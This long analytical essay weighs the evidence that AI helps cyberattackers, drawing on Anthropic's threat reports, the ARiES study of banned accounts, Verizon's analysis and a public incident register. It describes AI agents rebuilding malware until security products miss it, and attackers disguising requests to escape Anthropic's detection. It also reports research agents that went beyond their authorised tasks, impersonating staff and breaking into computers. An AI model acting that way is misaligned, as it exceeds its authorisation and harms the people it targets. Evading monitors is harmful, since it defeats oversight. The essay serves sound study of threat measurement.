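GTG-20006 is the best-corroborated of these cases. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted Ukrainian officials and soldiers, European diplomats and makers of military drones, sometimes through hotel Wi-Fi networks they might use. Anthropic reports that the group used Claude at every stage. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

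Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published at the end of July, gives evidence of the hotel campaign that doesn't depend on Anthropic's account. Microsoft has telemetry from its customers' machines and from sign-ins to its online services, so it could see the attacks from the targets' side. It found compromised Wi-Fi networks in several countries, published addresses and file fingerprints, and also attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard.

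AI's role in the campaign is less well corroborated. Microsoft writes that the group used AI to support "a significant portion" of its operations, but gives no number and little evidence. The clearest evidence is a malicious program whose code was so tidy and fully commented that Microsoft thought an AI might have helped write it. Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so its statement about AI may rest partly on what Anthropic told it. If so, the two reports contain only one independent observation of the AI. OpenAI's part in the investigation is unclear. Its October 2025 threat report, as described by The Stack, gave a more modest picture of suspected Chinese hackers, with prototypes of low-to-mid maturity malware. That doesn't contradict what Anthropic published a month later, since each company sees only its own users.

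Outside reports can also differ on who the attacker is. CPO Magazine notes that the security firm ReliaQuest had linked a similar hotel campaign to Fancy Bear, the Russian military intelligence group behind LameHug. Microsoft also saw similarities with Fancy Bear's methods but thinks the two groups work independently.

The group's identity matters for measuring uplift because Midnight Blizzard's earlier activity is on record. Microsoft reports that the group had used one of the campaign's main phishing techniques since August 2024, and judges that the technique was not fundamentally new. Someone with Microsoft's records could compare early 2025 with 2026 on how many organisations the group attacked per month, how many accounts it took over, and how long each version of its malware went undetected. The last measure would test Anthropic's suggestion that the group could now, "at least in theory",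 rebuild its tools faster than defenders could block them. This would be a real before-and-after comparison, though an imperfect one because Russia's priorities and budgets also change. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has published such a comparison.

Victims could help too, because they know what the attackers took and what it cost to recover. But Anthropic named none of GTG-1002's targets, so if one of them described the attack publicly, readers couldn't match its account to Anthropic's.

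### Three hours compared with what?

Anthropic's best evidence on the speed of attacks comes from attackers it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen login token (a digital key that lets software sign in) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, an affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. There is little reason to doubt these durations, because Anthropic's logs are timestamped.

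These break-in times are hard to interpret without knowing how long the same affiliates used to take. AI may have made a huge difference if their typical time fell from three days to three hours, but it may have made none if their fastest break-ins always took three hours. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals hunted for stolen credentials and resold access before AI. The time an attacker needs also depends on what the stolen token gives access to, since some tokens lead almost directly to an administrator's account and others lead nowhere. Anthropic also picked these cases for being notable, which favors very fast break-ins.

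The report's boldest claim has the same problem. Anthropic writes that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims that "even just a year ago" would have needed many skilled operators. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) repeated the claim. The claim compares this year with last year, and also attackers who use AI with those who don't. But in September 2025, a year before the report, GTG-1002 was already using Claude to do what Anthropic then called "the work of entire teams of experienced hackers". So by Anthropic's own account, some attackers had stopped needing a team by then.

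A more plausible claim is that running such a campaign came to require less skill. In 2025, GTG-1002 had to build its own software for directing Claude, which took skilled people. By 2026, anyone could download similar software, and Anthropic found several groups using it. This claim fits the evidence, but the case would be stronger if Anthropic had described how skilled the attackers already were. The few details it gives are mixed. One of the two students in GTG-10007 was not a beginner, having interned at a Chinese security company and been interviewing for a hacking job at another.

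The hacktivist is the strongest example. Working alone, this person broke into at least 14 organisations and built a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters in tens of millions of stolen records. Programmers know roughly how long it takes to build such a search engine by hand, so the saving in labour is easy to believe. It is much harder to judge how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI.

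### Efficiency and effectiveness

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an essay for the website Lawfare, Maschmeyer (2026) accepts that AI lets attackers do more with fewer resources, but sees little evidence that it makes them better at getting into systems unnoticed and achieving what they came for. He argues that attackers depend on deception, which AI is bad at, while defenders depend on detection, which it is good at. He therefore expects AI to help small groups attack poorly defended targets, but to do little for states, or even make them easier to catch.

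Unlike Anthropic, Maschmeyer compares attackers who used AI with attackers who didn't. A small group of hacktivists used Claude and ChatGPT to break into parts of the Mexican government and stole 150 gigabytes of data. About a month earlier, a hacktivist collective called Chronus had broken into the same government by traditional means and taken more than 15 times as much. The comparison shows that a very large theft doesn't require AI, but it can't rule out that AI made a difference, because gigabytes are a crude measure of harm and Maschmeyer doesn't say how many people Chronus needed. If Chronus had 60 members and the other group had two, the AI users may well have stolen more per person.

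He also counts GTG-1002's failures against most of its targets as evidence for his theory. That requires knowing how often human spies would have succeeded, which he knows no better than Anthropic does. And greater efficiency alone can raise total harm by letting a gang attack more companies.

Maschmeyer wrote in April 2026, before Anthropic's second report. The hacktivist with 14 break-ins fits his predictions. GTG-20006 fits them less well, because a capable state group used AI to stay hidden, a task he thought AI would do badly. He could answer that nobody has shown the group stayed hidden for longer than before, and Microsoft did catch it. But an experienced intelligence service went on using AI at every stage for months, which suggests that it found the results at least good enough. GTG-10007 also fits less well, because Maschmeyer had doubted that AI would come up with original exploits,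 and the group's automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group confirmed several of these in its own lab, but not all of them are known to be real.

Anthropic may be able to get closer to an answer without running an experiment, because each ban cuts an attacker off from Claude on a known date. Microsoft was still watching the hotel campaign when it published its report in July, so the two companies could check whether the attacks slowed after the accounts were banned, and for how long. Attackers can switch to another model or open new accounts, as one operator in the biology cases did within days, so a small drop wouldn't prove that Claude had contributed little. A sharp drop just after the ban, followed by a recovery when the group found a replacement, would be better evidence of uplift than anything in either report.

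## Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic bans many more attackers than it writes case reports about. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a study of 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. These accounts should give a better picture of ordinary misuse than the case reports do, but they are only some of the accounts Anthropic investigated and banned that year. The researchers kept the ones with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it.

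That selection rule probably favours heavy users. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic bans 1,000 accounts, of which 700 asked for help with three attack techniques each and 300 asked for help with sixteen each. If there is enough detail to include 10% of the light users and 80% of the heavy ones, the study would include 70 light users and 240 heavy ones. The median would then be sixteen techniques in the study, but three among all banned accounts. The real study's median was also sixteen, and outsiders can't tell how much the selection rule raised it.

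### From a log to a score

Anthropic first summarized what each account had done. The researchers then extracted the attack techniques from the summaries and matched them to version 18 of the ATT&CK catalogue. For example, if a user had asked Claude to disguise a malicious file, that counted as one observation of the technique "Obfuscated Files or Information". The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 observations, about 17 each, covering 482 techniques and all fourteen tactics that ATT&CK then had. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on most of the same data, an observation can mean that Claude either wrote code for a technique or carried it out as an agent.

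Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clearly the user meant harm, how skilled the user seemed, how the user tried to avoid detection, and any intelligence about who the user was. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tools.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how much the model could contribute to the harm, and through which interface. Claude Code and other routes that can automate actions score highest.
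- **Impact (up to 30 points)** combines the scores from Anthropic's automated misuse detectors with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Anthropic adds them, because it wants to know which accounts deserve attention. For example, a user might set out to attack someone and get Claude to build working malware, but have no known victim yet. With invented scores of 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 60. An investigator would want to know about this user before there is a victim. Guru and colleagues give another example, in which a beginner playing with a coding agent accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself and is just as dangerous as if it had been intended.

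Addition is a sensible choice for that purpose, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". An account that has caused no harm can score higher than one that has harmed people. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, received the maximum score of 100 for a campaign that failed against most of its targets.

ARiES doesn't measure uplift either, although the study sometimes treats it as if it did. Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's skill had only a weak correlation (0.28) with the rest of the score, and concluded that the attackers who get "the most uplift" aren't necessarily the more skilled ones. That may be true, but the score doesn't account for what the attackers could have done without Claude. An expert who has Claude type commands they could easily have typed themselves may score higher than a teenager who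 couldn't have written any malware alone, even though the teenager gained much more from Claude.

### From 33% to 56%

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the study's first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this to suggest that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. The rise is too large to be due to chance. If each half of the year had about 416 accounts, chance would rarely move the share by more than seven percentage points, and it rose by almost 23.

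But better detection could explain the rise. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use Claude at any time, 400 of them risky and 600 ordinary. In the first half of the year, Anthropic catches 100 risky attackers and 200 ordinary ones, so 33% of the banned accounts are risky. It then gets better at spotting risky accounts, and in the second half it catches 256 of them and again 200 ordinary ones. The risky share rises to 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed. The table compares this with two other ways to get the same result.

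| Invented scenario | Risky accounts | Risky caught | Ordinary accounts | Ordinary caught | Risky share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the year | 400 | 100 | 600 | 200 | 33% |
| Second half: better detection of risky accounts | 400 | 256 | 600 | 200 | 56% |
| Second half: ordinary attackers move to other models | 400 | 100 | 234 | 78 | 56% |
| Second half: more risky attackers | 1,024 | 256 | 600 | 200 | 56% |

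The number of dangerous attackers increased only in the bottom row. To tell which row describes what happened, Anthropic would need to know the total numbers of dangerous and ordinary attackers on its service, but it can't count the attackers it misses. For the same reason, a rise in bans wouldn't be enough to support the study's claim that more attackers are using AI.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection "may have contributed to this increase", but don't estimate how much it contributed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary on the company's news page, repeats the increase from 33% to 56% without this caveat.

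Better detection can also raise the score of an account that Anthropic would have caught anyway. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals that Anthropic uses to rate an attacker's risk. Suppose a user makes 50 malicious requests. If the old detectors flag 10 of them and new detectors flag 30, the same behaviour looks worse. Guru and colleagues found that removing the skill rating left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, but they report no such check for detection. Anthropic could run one fairly easily by applying the detectors it had in March 2025 to the whole year, dropping the accounts they would have missed, and rescoring the rest.

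There is some evidence of a real change. Guru and colleagues saw more users with low or middling skill ask for help with live operations, which previously only a small group of high-risk users had done. But the techniques changed much less than the scores. The median number of techniques per account was sixteen in both halves of the year. The changes that the study reports for individual techniques are all 12% or less, while the share of accounts with at least a medium score grew by two thirds. Some of that contrast may come from the cut-off. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an average rise of six points would raise the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%.

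Almost none of the accounts rated "medium or higher" were above medium, so the label also sounds more alarming than it is. Verizon received the first eleven months of the data, covering 793 attackers, and reports that under 1% of them, or at most seven, were rated high or critical. Even if all 39 accounts that Anthropic added for the final month had been high or critical, the total would be 46 of 832, or less than 6%. So nearly all of the jump came from accounts scoring medium instead of low.

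### Early and late stages

Most of the observations in Anthropic's study come from the earlier stages of attackers' operations. Some attackers did use AI in "the later, more complex stages", and Anthropic's summary lists this as its first conclusion. Claude helped 67% of the accounts to develop malware, and 84% to get past defences, for example by disguising files or disabling security software. It helped only 54 accounts (6.5%) with lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Lateral movement made up about 100 of the 13,873 observations (0.7%). Lateral movement, privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's rights), exfiltration (copying data out) and impact together made up 8.7%. Guru and colleagues write that this pattern "remained stable" over the year.

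The claim of a shift rests on smaller changes within that pattern. From the first half of the year to the second, account discovery (listing the user accounts on a system) rose 8.9% and automated exfiltration rose 6.2%, while phishing fell 8.6% and the development of malware and other tools fell 12%. If these are relative changes, as the wording suggests, an 8.9% rise means that a technique seen 100 times in the first half was seen about 109 times in the second. Guru and colleagues call this a "subtle directional shift", which seems right. The summary's claim that attackers' use of AI "shifted" from getting in to what they do once inside is harder to reconcile with a stable pattern.

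It isn't certain that these attackers had broken into any network. Guru and colleagues argue that the techniques on the rise imply that the attacker has already got in, but an observation can also mean that Claude wrote code for a technique. A program that lists the accounts on a victim's computer would count as account discovery even if its author was still testing it at home. The same problem affects one of the study's most common techniques, collecting data from an infected machine, which 56% of accounts used. That step comes late in an actual attack, but the logged activity may only be the writing of a feature for unfinished malware.

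The low figure for lateral movement, by contrast, may understate how useful attackers find AI inside a network, because most of the 832 accounts may never have got into one. If only 83 of them did, the 54 that used Claude for lateral movement would be about two thirds of those that could have. To judge that, we'd need to know how many accounts reached this stage.

The shares also depend on how MITRE defines its categories. Defence evasion, the largest tactic in the study, was very broad, with 64 techniques across computers and mobile phones. In April 2026, MITRE split the version for computers into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Classifying the same logs under the new scheme would produce two smaller categories instead of the dominant one that Guru and colleagues found.

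### Common techniques and rare ones

Verizon's analysis used Anthropic's labels, so it can't confirm that Anthropic labelled the activity correctly. Unlike Anthropic, Verizon examined whether attackers use AI for well-known methods or rare ones. ATT&CK lists known malicious programs and hacking tools, along with the techniques each one uses. For each of 9,897 observations, Verizon counted how many of these programs use the same technique, and the median was 55. Under 2.5% of the observations involved a rare technique, with at most one known example. One of these involved malware that hides in the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads.

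This is good evidence that attackers mostly used Claude for familiar techniques. It can't show whether anyone invented a new one, because the method counts only techniques listed in ATT&CK, as Verizon acknowledges. The median also gives popular techniques extra weight, since it counts a technique each time an attacker uses it.

Claude's uplift is harder to judge. If 55 programs already do something, an attacker without AI could often have downloaded or bought one of them, which suggests that Claude added little. But antivirus companies also know those programs, and a fresh version written by Claude may be much harder to recognise, even if it works no better. Of the accounts, 65% asked for help with disguising files or code. Measuring this benefit would require running the old and new versions against real security products, which neither Anthropic nor Verizon reports doing.

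Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect, and adds that this may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. The rarity figures support the claim that the techniques are known, but the data don't show that AI is automating them or scaling them up. Showing scale would require a count of attacks, and showing automation would require separating the cases where Claude acted as an agent from those where it only wrote code.

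Verizon also looked at the 837 observations that concerned initial access. Phishing made up 44% of them and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. Yet phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's own records has barely changed in the past few years, and Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. It adds that its data does not cover fraud against individuals, where AI may have helped more.

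In Verizon's version of the data, the median attacker sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Verizon's web page promoting the report changes this to "15%", followed by the words "different attack techniques are now being bolstered by generative AI". The sentence would be wrong even without the percent sign, because 15 is the number for a typical attacker and the total in Anthropic's study was 482. The trade press also changed the meaning. Help Net Security titled its article on the 832 accounts *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, but the study has no figures on how many attacks succeeded.

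### Agents in a catalogue of techniques

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK doesn't capture what makes the most dangerous attackers dangerous. Two attackers might each scan a network, exploit a flaw and steal some passwords. One asks Claude for a script at each step, runs the scripts by hand and takes a week. The other has built software that lets an AI agent do all three steps in an hour and decide what to try next. Both would get the same three entries in version 18 of ATT&CK, which had no entry for an agent that links the steps, chooses where to go next or acts without human approval.

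The study's main example is GTG-1002, the group that ran the most autonomous campaign in the data. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of the medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. An analyst would not have identified the group from those counts.

Anthropic is talking to MITRE about new categories, and the gap has already narrowed. In October, MITRE added AI-related techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. But most people who use ATT&CK are defenders, who often can't tell an agent's traces from those of an ordinary script. Companies that can read the agents' logs could most easily apply categories for AI agents, so counts in those categories would depend heavily on what AI companies chose to publish.

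### What one company can't see

Anthropic sees only the work that attackers bring to Claude. An attacker who writes phishing emails with ChatGPT and malware with Claude will appear in its data only as a malware writer. Since 80% of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code, a tool for programmers, it isn't surprising that their users wanted help with code more than anything else. OpenAI or Google might find a very different mix of misuse among their own users, and adding up each company's figures would count some attackers twice.

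Anthropic also sees only the misuse it detects. Skilled attackers may be better at making each request look innocent, for instance by claiming to be testing a client's security, so the study could be missing the people who matter most. But anyone who makes thousands of requests through an agent gives Anthropic many more chances to catch them. These errors push in opposite directions, and the 832 accounts can't show which is larger, because Anthropic caught all of them.

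The study also doesn't report a success rate. Its impact score combines actual and potential harm, and malware that Claude wrote may run months later on a machine Anthropic doesn't know about. Bans make success even harder to track because Anthropic loses its view of the attacker.

Anthropic cannot see how attackers use open-weight models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of these models on hacking tasks. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that they performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was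 nearly seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so these results are better evidence of the gap between models than of what either could do to a real company.

Attackers have other reasons to prefer open-weight models. AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either version of Claude. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI also points out that a developer can't monitor or ban people who run a model on their own computers. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. By June, an attacker who had lost access to it in March, the last month of Anthropic's study, could download a model about as good at short hacking tasks and run it without leaving logs for anyone to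 study.

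## A public register of 289 AI-assisted attacks

If an attacker's model leaves no logs with an AI company, evidence of AI use has to come from elsewhere, such as the victim's machines or files the attacker left behind. In autumn 2026 Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built a public register of AI-assisted attacks, *AI Hacking Incidents*. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI. He acknowledged that the register had "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong", and invited corrections.

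Each entry is one operation since January 2023 that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has written about, and in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. On 17 November 2026 the register had 289 entries, each with a grade for the evidence:

- **Confirmed (146 entries):** the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and offers evidence such as company logs, recovered prompts or malware that contacts a language model.
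- **Strong (110):** a credible firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code.
- **Suspected (33):** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim.

The grades concern only whether attackers used AI. A case can be "confirmed" even if the attack failed, or would have worked just as well without AI.

| Year | Entries | AI did attack work | Share |
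|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"AI did attack work" covers 25 cases in which AI ran the attack on its own and 67 in which it was semi-autonomous. In the other 197, it only assisted a human.

### What counts as one attack

Each entry counts once, whatever the size of the attack. One of the 27 entries for 2024 is the fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which a video call with faked colleagues persuaded an employee to pay out about $25 million. Five others are government-linked groups that had used ChatGPT for tasks such as research and scripting. OpenAI and Microsoft named all five in a joint announcement that February. Three more entries come from a report that OpenAI published in October. Without those two publications, the register would have only 19 entries for 2024, even though the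 attackers would have done the same things.

At least four of the 2024 entries are failed attempts to impersonate a chief executive, at LastPass, WPP, Ferrari and Wiz. The public knows about them because the targets noticed the fake and someone disclosed it. Companies have less reason to disclose failed attacks that are dull or embarrassing, so dividing the register's successful attacks by its total wouldn't give the success rate of AI-assisted attacks.

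### How much of the rise is real

Because the register includes some failed attacks, the earlier formula for published attacks needs a small change:

entries = operations that use AI × chance that someone notices the AI × chance that someone publishes the case × chance that the register's editors find it

If the pace up to mid-November continues, the register will have about 201 entries for 2026, 2.5 times as many as for 2025. A 36% rise in each of the last three factors would produce that increase even if attackers' behavior did not change.

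All three probably rose. Analysts have learned to recognize AI agents, and since October they have been able to classify them using MITRE's new AI techniques. Companies also publish more often. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series that describes several operations at a time, had editions in February, May, September and November. The last factor probably rose because Miessler built the register in late 2026, so for 2023 and 2024 he had to rely on old articles whose writers had thought AI worth mentioning. Investigators haven't yet found or written up many of the attacks from 2026, which biases the register in the other direction.

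General attention to AI does not explain well why the kind of attack changed, though. From 2025 to 2026, entries in which AI only assisted a human rose from 67 to 98, while those in which AI did attack work rose from 13 to 79. More attention to AI should raise both by about the same proportion. If reporting alone explained the difference, the chance of reaching the register would have to have grown about four times as much for attacks in which AI did attack work as for those in which it only assisted.

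Changes in what gets reported could explain part of that. An email written by a chatbot was news in 2024 but is hardly worth a blog post now, while security firms are keen to write about agents. The line between "assisted" and "semi-autonomous" is also a matter of judgement. Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale and puts the breach of Mexican government systems at the lowest level, where a human directs the attack and AI writes the scripts. But the attacker used Claude Code, which can run commands itself, so another analyst might have rated it higher. If the register's editors had classed ten such cases in 2026 as "assisted" instead of "semi-autonomous", the share would drop from 45% to 39%.

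Still, a fourfold difference is hard to explain away, and there is reason to expect a real change. In 2024 models were too weak to run much of an attack, but by 2026 anyone could download software that directs AI agents to hack. Miessler keeps a second list of 154 such open-source programs, and 26 groups have used 14 of them in real attacks. The register is therefore fairly good evidence that AI-run attacks became more common in 2026, but it can't show how large the increase was or whether those attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones.

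A better estimate would use only publishers that reported regularly in both years and compare how many new operations each described. That would remove the effect of new reporting programmes, but not the effect of better detection.

### What one good case proves

The register is most useful for questions that one well-documented case can settle, such as whether a type of attack exists and whether it had appeared by a given date. The first use may be earlier than the date listed. For example, the five groups that used ChatGPT appear under February 2024, the month of the announcement, although they must have used it before then.

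The quality of each case matters more here than the number of cases, and most have only one source. Of the 289 cases, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through another incident database. Even if all 57 are among the 146 "confirmed" cases, the other 89 lack a second publisher. Often only the AI company could have seen the attacker using AI, as with the espionage group GTG-1002. Even a second publisher may have learned about the AI use from the first, as Microsoft may have done in the hotel Wi-Fi campaign.

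Miessler's rule of one operation per entry is stricter than the OECD monitor's. At least three of the monitor's entries summarise CrowdStrike reports, including *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025) and *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026). A monthly count of the monitor's entries therefore partly reflects when CrowdStrike publishes its reports.

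Most of the growth in Miessler's register since 2025 has come from AI-run attacks. The AI Incident Database, which collects public and expert reports of AI harms of every kind, shows a different trend. MIT researchers, who use a language model to classify its entries, found that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Around half of the reports now involve tools that generate video, voices or images. Both trends may be real, but the difference may also reflect how incidents get noticed. Ordinary people can recognise and report a fake video of a celebrity, while hardly anyone outside a security firm can spot an AI agent in a server's logs. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* cautions that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

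### Google's AI-built zero-day

Investigators who can't see an attacker's prompts have to infer AI use from what the attacker leaves behind. In the best-known example, from May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. Prominent criminals had teamed up to break into many systems at once. Their Python script got past two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) on a popular open-source tool for administering computers, but the user still needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the tool's maker, which issued a fix.

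Google doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it had no logs to check. It based its conclusion on the script, which had a neat, textbook layout and was full of explanatory notes and detailed help menus. The script also included an invented severity score, a rating from 0 to 10 that specialists normally assign once a flaw is known. A criminal has little reason to make one up for a flaw that nobody else knows about, but language models often add plausible details that nobody asked for.

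On this basis Google had "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence that AI helped write the exploit is good, but the evidence that it helped find the flaw is weaker, because a person could have found the flaw, described it to a chatbot and received the same tidy script. Google argues that language models are good at finding this kind of flaw. The tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the two-factor rule. This didn't cause a crash, so the usual automated scanners would probably have missed it, but human reviewers find contradictions like this too. Whether AI helped find the flaw matters for uplift because finding a zero-day usually takes much rarer skills than writing a script to exploit one.

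It is also unclear whether the exploit would have worked in practice. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls the exploit "working" in its headline and the case the first "confirmed" one, but also reports that errors in the criminals' implementation likely interfered with the exploit's use. Google wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" the planned attack, while OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) says the attack was "proactively detected and stopped". If the criminals' own errors would have stopped them, the case is evidence that they used AI but not that AI helped them succeed.

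Such a case fits two of Miessler's grades, so they don't determine how far to trust it. Google was the main investigator and gave forensic detail, which fits "confirmed", but it inferred the AI's role from the code, which fits "strong".

John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI "there are probably many more out there". He is probably right that Google has missed some, but one detected case is not enough to estimate how many.

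### How often the clues mislead

The reliability of a clue such as tidy code depends on how common AI use is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tidy code appears in 60% of the malicious scripts that attackers write with AI and 3% of those they write by hand. In an early year, attackers use AI for 20 out of 1,000 scripts. Analysts flag 12 of the 20 as AI-written, but also 29 handwritten scripts, so most of their labels are wrong. A few years later, attackers use AI for 600 out of 1,000. The analysts flag 360 of those and only 12 handwritten ones, so 97% of their labels are right, but they miss the other 240 AI-written scripts.

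In this example, labels grow ninefold while the actual number of AI-written scripts grows thirtyfold. So the register may include more false alarms among its older entries and omit more of the newer real cases. Attackers can also make the clue less useful by telling the model to leave out comments.

Other clues are harder to fake or explain away. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Investigators can read the built-in prompt and the model's name in the program itself. In CANFAIL, malware that Google links to suspected Russian hackers, the code includes comments saying that certain blocks are never used. These comments look like a model's notes on filler it was told to write. Google also blames AI for the filler in a related program, LONGSTREAM, which checks the computer's daylight-saving setting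 32 times. This evidence is weaker, since ordinary tools can also pad malware with junk code.

Shared mistakes can also help show that attackers used AI. CSIS notes that two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, have the same encryption flaws, which are specific to templates from WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. But the developers of one may have copied code from the other.

Speed is the least specific clue of AI use, because an ordinary script can also carry out one step after another within seconds. In November 2026 the German web host Mittwald disclosed that an attacker had compromised 56 customer projects. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that the company suspected AI because only seconds passed between some of the attacker's steps. Mittwald gave no other evidence, and didn't immediately respond when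 asked how it had ruled out ordinary scripts. Stronger evidence would be that the attacker ran into an unexpected error and, seconds later, tried something sensible that couldn't have been scripted in advance.

### India's warning about AI-assisted payment fraud

The same month, India's government cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that had led to unauthorised payments at banks and payment processors. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers changed business records or approval relationships, then let the normal payment process send the money. CERT-In did not reveal how much money went missing or who was responsible.

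None of that requires AI, since a dishonest clerk can change the account number on a supplier's record. CERT-In's clearest description of AI comes from separate investigations in other sectors, where it found AI agents that carried out several tasks in parallel and changed their methods after errors or blocked attempts. This behaviour distinguishes an agent from a simple script, though a skilled human team would also show much of it. The Hacker News quotes no prompts, logs or recovered files that would let outsiders check CERT-In's account.

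CERT-In's other warnings are more specific. In one, it wrote that AI agents had cut the time from initial access to final impact "from days to a few hours" in a campaign against Indian companies. This is at least a comparison, but its value depends on how many attacks were counted on each side and whether the victims were similar. In another, CERT-In named a group, Crafty Falcon, and four hacking tools the group used to automate its attacks, including PentAGI and CAIRN. This is the easiest of CERT-In's claims to check, because other investigators can look for traces of those tools. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, another government body, reported losses of tens of millions of rupees or more. With further reports from the banks, this could become one of the better-documented cases of harm, but investigators would still have to show what the AI contributed.

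### Real AI, but no criminal

An investigator can correctly find that a program uses AI but mistake it for evidence of a real attack. In August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program did use a language model to write its malicious scripts, but it was a research prototype from New York University, and no criminal is known to have used it. Sophos now describes it as most likely an academic proof of concept.

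ESET had found a file, and a file alone doesn't show who made it or whether anyone has used it in an attack. Better detection of AI-written code therefore wouldn't have prevented this mistake. An entry in a register of attacks needs evidence of a victim, or at least a target.

An incident with a known target may still not be a criminal attack. In October 2026 AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI for weaknesses and impersonated members of its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* explains that the agents came from a safety evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs and accessed no private data. Anyone who saw only the server logs could easily have mistaken this for a criminal AI attack. CERT-In has also disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation went beyond their authorised tasks and got into computers in India. Such cases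 will cause more false alarms as companies test more capable agents.

### What attackers' own files reveal

Missed cases are probably the bigger problem. Sophos, which has over 625,000 customers, reports that in many incidents telemetry doesn't show whether AI helped the attacker, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is likely higher than any vendor can prove. For example, a password-stealing program behaves the same way on a victim's machine whether a person or a model wrote it.

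One of Sophos's own cases shows how much can stay hidden. In May 2026 its analysts found an unauthorised device in a customer's network that held an attacker's complete setup for developing malware. The attacker ran about a dozen AI agents, one of them using Claude Opus 4.5, through Cursor, a commercial coding assistant. The agents read articles by security researchers, picked out attack techniques and wrote programs to reproduce them. They tested these programs on one virtual machine with Sophos's protection, one with CrowdStrike's and one with neither. They produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 ways of getting past security software. The attacker, whom Sophos calls STAC6994, later deployed ransomware and stole data.

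Sophos found no sign of AI inside the malware the attacker deployed. An investigator who had seen only the ransomware would have had little reason to suspect AI and would probably have recorded the case as an ordinary attack. Sophos discovered the use of AI because the attacker left the device where Sophos could examine it, and few investigators are that lucky.

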